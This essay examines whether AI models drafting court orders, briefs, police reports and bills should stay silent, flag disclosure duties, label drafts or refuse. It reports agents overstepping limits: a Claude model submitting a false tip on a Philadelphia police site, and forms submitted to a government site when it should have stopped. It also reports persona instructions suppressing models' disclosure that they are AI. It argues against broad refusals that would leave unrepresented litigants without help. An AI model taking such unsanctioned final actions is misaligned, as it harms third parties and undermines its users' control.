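Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* defends the first premise. Under Rule 11, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has read the filing and made reasonable inquiries, and the article argues this safeguard works "regardless of who—or what—prepared the first draft". Legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, quoted in Lat's *New Court Rules For AI*, likewise blames fake citations on "bad lawyering" that existing rules can punish. The Illinois Supreme Court has advised judges not to make lawyers disclose AI use. Its advice isn't binding, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway, according to the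 National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*.

The second premise comes from the ghostwriting debate. In 1978 the American Bar Association's ethics committee said that the court had to know at least that a lawyer had helped. The committee reversed itself in *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), reasoning that a ghostwriting lawyer makes no statement to the court and that the help has no bearing on who should win. Silence is therefore honest unless the client claims to have had no legal help and that claim can be attributed to the lawyer. The North Carolina State Bar agrees, except where a court order or a law requires disclosure.

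Critics had worried that judges, who read papers more leniently when the person filing them has no lawyer, would extend that leniency to papers secretly written by a professional. The committee replied that judges would notice good drafting and see no need for leniency, and that bad drafting would bring no advantage. This reply is weaker for AI, because a brief full of invented cases can look as polished as a good one.

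A more basic objection is that these arguments justify silence towards the court but not towards the client. A ghostwriting lawyer who knew the judge required a disclosure and didn't tell the client would be doing a bad job. A defender of silence could reply that an assistant usually doesn't know which court is involved, and that adults can look up the rules themselves. That is a fair answer for a request like Lord Justice Birss's, which contained no sign that the text was for a judgment, but not when the user has pasted the judge's rules into the chat.

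### The case for flagging

1. People who sign official records can get into trouble by breaking a disclosure or verification duty they have never heard of.
2. An assistant sometimes has good evidence that such a duty applies, and can mention it in a sentence.
3. The user can ignore the sentence, so it doesn't take any decision away from them.
4. So the assistant should write the draft and tell the user about the duty.

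*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) supports this indirectly. It argues that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it acts for unless that would break the law, and that loyalty requires more than following directions efficiently. The paper also raises the concern that companies could secretly instruct an assistant to act against its user. For example, a company might tell its legal drafting assistant never to mention disclosure rules, so that the product seems effortless to use.

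Not knowing the rules is a particular problem for people without lawyers. Judge Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires any party who uses generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose it and make a certification. His rules also apply to people who represent themselves, according to Yeary (2026), who advises lawyers to check each judge's own orders. Someone who goes to court only once is unlikely to find such a rule unaided. Even lawyers can't always tell which rule will apply before the court assigns a judge. The assistant should therefore suggest checking the judge's rules, unless it already has the text of the rule.

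An assistant can also offer to write the disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) points out that academic publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, although authors find it demanding. A 2023 court order by Judge Fuentes in Illinois, quoted in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, required filers to name the AI tool and explain how they had used it. An assistant can describe what it did in the conversation, but the user must add whatever happened afterwards.

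The main objection is warning fatigue, in which people stop reading a warning they see repeatedly. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes users who start to treat AI disclaimers as background text. It adds that a line such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" may raise trust, because readers take it as a sign of honesty. A judge's clerk who saw that line under every draft might check the drafts less.

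An assistant could warn less often and more specifically. Suppose people ask it for 1,000 legal drafts, 50 of them for courts with an AI rule. If it warns everyone, only 5% of the warnings are relevant. If it warns only when the conversation mentions a court filing, it might give 100 warnings and reach 40 of the 50 people who need one. Ten people would not get a warning they need, but 40% of the warnings would be relevant, so users would have more reason to read them.

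*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings about AI risks, also recommends putting serious concerns first and limiting repetition. Its participants were paid American volunteers who already used ChatGPT or Claude, so they may not resemble clerks who see warnings at work every day. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests showing disclaimers only where errors are especially common, and speculates that they work best on new users. If so, a general reminder would help a litigant writing her first brief more than it would help a clerk, who needs something specific, such as "I haven't seen the four declarations cited in paragraph 9."

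### The case for annotation

1. Readers of an official record have an interest in knowing how someone produced it, because this affects what they should check and whom they should question.
2. They don't see the chat, so a flag doesn't reach them.
3. The user may prefer not to tell them.
4. The assistant can reach them only through the draft.
5. So the assistant should state in the draft that AI helped to write it.

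Companies building assistants can easily overlook the people this argument is meant to protect. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes systems organised around one person. A standard chat format has a single "user" role, and training rewards the reply that suits that user. A defendant reading an AI-drafted order would be a "non-user", the review's term for people affected by an assistant they don't operate, including those exposed to its output.

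*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds a legal argument for considering such people. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also protects third parties, because nobody could safely deal with an agent if the law always favoured the person giving the instructions. This argument is good when an AI agent deals with a court directly, but weaker when an assistant only gives a user a draft, because the user then deals with the court and owes it any disclosure.

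Ghostwriting offers a precedent for annotation. One American professional rule, quoted in *Ghostwriting Controversy*, lets lawyers draft papers for people without signing them, but requires the words "Prepared with the assistance of counsel", which disclose the help without naming the lawyer. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) argues that a useful disclosure should specify where and how the author used AI, because a bare statement of use tells a reader little.

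There is some evidence that people don't disclose their use of AI when others would like to know. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, found that 25.9% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of workers said they would. The most common approach among workers was to disclose only if asked. But about three-quarters of clients did not expect workers to volunteer it, even though they were paying for the work. A defendant has more at stake than a freelancer's client, so the comparison with official records is limited.

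Annotation also puts words into a document that someone else will sign. If a lawyer discards most of the draft and writes her own, a sentence saying that AI drafted the brief becomes misleading. It could also reduce the reader's trust in her, as experiments on disclosure have found. A careful user can correct or delete the sentence, but then she decides what readers learn, just as she would after a flag. Annotation is most useful when a rule requires a statement in the document, because it saves the user from writing one.

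### The case for refusal

1. People who rely on judgments, statutes and police reports need someone with authority to have read them.
2. AI can produce such texts faster than anyone can read them.
3. An assistant can't find out whether a user will review a draft, and a careless user can ignore a flag or delete an annotation.
4. So the assistant should refuse to draft official records unless it has good evidence that someone will review them.

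Nobody cited here defends a refusal this broad. The prosecutors in King County, Washington, come closest. They refuse to accept police narratives written with AI, which isn't quite the same as wanting assistants not to write them.

A broad refusal would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Rhodes's *Giving Up the Ghost* (2013) says Alaska's 1993 opinion on ghostwriting aimed to help low-income people who couldn't otherwise get legal representation. The Decoder, citing a study by Shah and Levy, reports that people without lawyers filed 41,490 cases in American federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the average before AI. AI may explain only part of the increase, and Cohen-Sasson finds that the increase does not closely match the poorest groups. Still, many litigants have nobody else to ask if an assistant refuses, whereas a judge can ask a clerk.

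Someone who favours refusal could limit it to people with public power, such as judges and police officers. These officials have staff or colleagues, and the public is entitled to the officials' own judgment. But an assistant can't easily tell a clerk from a law student, and a careless judge could switch to another company's model. Refusal would most affect judges who disclosed who they were and intended to check the draft.

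A narrower refusal is much easier to defend. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. Under this rule, an assistant would refuse to help someone lie to a court but could still draft an order for a judge to read, since that is legal in most places.

### Six requests

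The best response depends on how much the assistant knows about where the text is going, whether there is a duty to disclose, and whether the text contains a false statement. It also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people without lawyers can still get help, and how many needless warnings users would see.

The request itself can show where the text will go. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, treats it as significant when a user will send a text immediately and unchanged, or when the consequences fall on someone whose side the assistant hasn't heard. One of its examples, an incident write-up based on the user's own version of a shift, is much like a police report.

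| Request | Silence | Flag | Annotation | Refusal | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law clerk wants a draft order | The clerk may miss invented facts | The clerk learns what to check | The assistant pre-empts the judge's choice about disclosure | The clerk loses help with legitimate work | Draft and flag |
| A litigant's court requires an AI declaration | She may break the rule | She learns about the rule | She gets the declaration she needs | She may have no other help | Flag and annotate |
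| A user wants a certificate falsely denying AI use | The assistant helps to deceive the court | The court still gets a false certificate | The draft contradicts itself | The assistant does not write the lie | Refuse the certificate, help with the rest |
| An officer wants a mandatory AI notice removed | The assistant helps to break the law | The officer learns the law but still gets the clean copy | The notice stays | The notice stays | Refuse to remove it, and explain why |
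| A councillor with no applicable rule wants a bill | He may miss provisions he never requested | He learns which provisions to consider | Colleagues learn of AI use without his agreement | He loses legitimate help | Draft and flag the additions |
| An agent is told to file a document that nobody will review | Errors go straight into the record | Nobody reads the warning in time | Readers get a label and the errors | A person has to take the last step | Refuse to file, hand over the draft |

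A law clerk who asks an assistant to draft an order has said what the text is for, and an error in an order could change someone's rights for days, as happened in Mississippi. The most useful flag is therefore about false content. If the assistant hasn't seen the complaint or the declarations, it should say so and leave a bracketed blank for any name it doesn't have. It could add once that chambers may have a policy on AI, but it needn't repeat this to a clerk who asks for ten orders a week. It should include a new list of unchecked facts with every draft.

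If the litigant tells the assistant that Judge Broderick has her case, or pastes in his rules, the assistant should put the required disclosure where the judge wants it. It can draft the certification, but should leave it unsigned and list the cases she needs to look up before signing. If she worries that the disclosure will make the judge take her less seriously, the assistant can acknowledge that, but hiding her AI use would break a rule and could do her more harm.

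An assistant should refuse to add the false certificate "No generative AI was used to prepare this document" to the end of a brief it has just drafted. Even the American Bar Association's defence of ghostwriting does not cover a false denial of help. Flagging the sentence isn't enough, because the user already knows it is untrue.

An assistant should respond differently if the user wants a letter denying that AI wrote an older brief. In *State v. Smith*, decided in December 2026, a Nebraska lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist but denied that generative AI had written the passage. The state's supreme court referred her for possible discipline because lawyers must check citations whether or not they use AI, but it did not determine where the fake cases came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) criticises an online tracker for listing the case as an AI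 incident anyway. An assistant asked to draft her denial would have no direct evidence that it was false, so the assistant should help and remind her that the statement has to be true.

**The police officer.** California law requires the AI notice, so an assistant that knows it is working on a Californian police report shouldn't produce a copy without it. It could offer to move the notice to another place the law allows. If the officer says he threw away the AI draft and wrote the report himself, the notice may no longer be accurate, and the assistant should help him find out whether it still applies. In a state without such a law, the assistant should mention that the department may have its own policy, then do as he asks.

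The officer can easily delete the notice himself, so the assistant's refusal has little practical effect unless the report software prevents this. The assistant would still avoid taking part, and it would not report him to anyone.

Councillor Ramiro Rosário had no duty to disclose that ChatGPT had drafted his water-meter bill. A list of the provisions he hadn't asked for, such as the 30-day deadline, would have helped him more than a note about disclosure. He could then have kept, changed or removed each one and defended the result to his colleagues. It is harder to decide whether the assistant should also suggest telling them about ChatGPT. One optional sentence would be little trouble for him, but it would be advice about how to treat colleagues rather than a warning about a rule.

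### When the assistant does the filing

When an AI agent files a document itself instead of handing over a draft, the user loses the last chance to read it before it is filed. The agent also has information about where the document is going. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes assistants as acting independently within the scope of the user's goals. Filing the document is the user's goal, so that limit gives the agent no reason to stop. The reason has to come from the interests of the people who will receive the document.

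Agents have already submitted forms to public bodies when they shouldn't have. In July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a separate incident, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

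Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of these and similar cases as minimal. They came from Anthropic's own testing and internal use, not from a lawyer's instructions, so they don't show how often agents file legal documents unread. They do show that a model can take the last step when it was supposed to stop. If the Philadelphia tip had carried an AI label, the police would have known its origin, but the tip would still have been false.

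A deadline makes refusal harder to justify. If an appeal is due at midnight and the user is asleep, filing it unread may be better for her than not filing. The agent should avoid this situation by asking her to review the document earlier in the day. If she reads it and tells the agent to file at 11 p.m., the agent can go ahead because a person has reviewed it. If she says she will never read it, the agent should prepare everything and leave her to submit it. She might still submit it unread, but she would at least have adopted it herself.

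### Which answers depend on contested values

Refusing to write a false certificate is justified under every criterion. The assistant knows what the certificate is for and that it is false, the harm could be serious, and an honest litigant loses nothing. Few users will ask for one, so there is no risk of users tiring of refusals. The case for including a court-required declaration is almost as strong, provided the assistant knows the rule. So is the case for telling the user which facts it hasn't checked, if the list is short and specific.

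If an assistant stops before filing a document that the user hasn't reviewed, it creates a real difficulty for someone with a deadline and no lawyer, but she can resolve it by reading the document. The answer for the Californian officer depends more on facts than on values, because it varies by state and with how much of the AI draft remains.

People will disagree more about the clerk's order. Someone who thinks the judge's adoption of the text is enough will see no reason to annotate it unless a rule requires it. Others read an opinion for the judge's own reasoning and may want every AI-drafted passage labelled, even if that somewhat limits the judge's freedom. The assistant shouldn't add a label by default, because courts can make their own rules and are answerable for them. That is a judgment about who should decide, and someone who thinks courts have been too slow to act might reasonably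 reject it.

People disagree in a similar way about self-represented litigants. Helping them write longer complaints may give them a fairer chance, but it also gives courts and opponents more to read. Criteria can't determine how much extra work courts should accept to give one person access. Still, refusing help to everyone seems a poor way to reduce that work, because it also harms people with strong cases.

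### Notes that users paste or delete

A flag can end up in the record by accident, as part of the assistant's reply did in Esquel. This is mostly a layout problem. If the assistant puts the draft in a separate file or a clearly marked block, with the flag outside it, a user who copies the draft won't copy the flag with it.

Scattering notes through a draft to expose careless users would turn a client's work into a trap for the client. It would also catch users who are forgetful but not necessarily careless.

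Bracketed blanks mark gaps that the user has to fill. An order issued with "[name of declarant]" in it would be embarrassing, but readers would see at once that something was missing, whereas they might take an invented name for a real one. If the assistant annotates a draft, it should use a sentence that would make sense in the published record, such as "An AI assistant prepared the first draft of this order." A note such as "Remember to check the citations" would confuse the parties if it were left in.

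Deletion is probably the more common problem. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people did not feel they owned text AI had written for them but still declared themselves its authors. Many such users would presumably remove a label. Companies can also instruct the model not to add one. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), which tested whether models disclose that they are AI, a simple instruction to play a named person cut most text models' disclosure rate from almost 100% to below 50%. A default that labels drafts could be just as easy to switch off.

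Labels can also mislead when users delete them. Suppose a court receives 500 filings, AI assistants drafted and labelled 100 of them, and users removed the label from 80 of those. If the judge assumes that people wrote all 480 unlabelled filings without AI, she is wrong about one in six. With no labels at all, the same assumption would have been wrong about 100 filings instead of 80, but she might have been less confident in it.

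A note can do some good even if the user deletes it, because the user has seen it and made a choice. If the chat log survives, it also shows that the user knew. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), which is about scholarship, favors this kind of evidence, such as a documented workflow, over a detector's score for the finished text. But courts would need a rule requiring people to keep the log, and an assistant can only suggest it.

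### Whether a watermark replaces the label

A watermark like Claude's stays in the text after the user deletes a label, and it doesn't attribute to anyone a statement they didn't make. It is therefore better than annotation for finding undisclosed drafting later, at least in long passages that nobody has rewritten much.

A watermark does much less for an ordinary reader, who generally can't test for it. Even a positive test wouldn't show how AI was involved, the detail the *Faceted Proposal* calls for. A watermark can't satisfy a court rule or police law that requires a statement people can read, so the assistant should still help write that statement.

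Where no rule exists, watermarking weakens the case for having the model label every draft. One reason to label is to leave evidence that someone may need later, and a watermark sometimes does that without relying on the user. The other reason is to tell readers while they can still ask questions or object. That requires a visible statement, which the user can make more accurately because the assistant doesn't know what happened to the draft after the chat.
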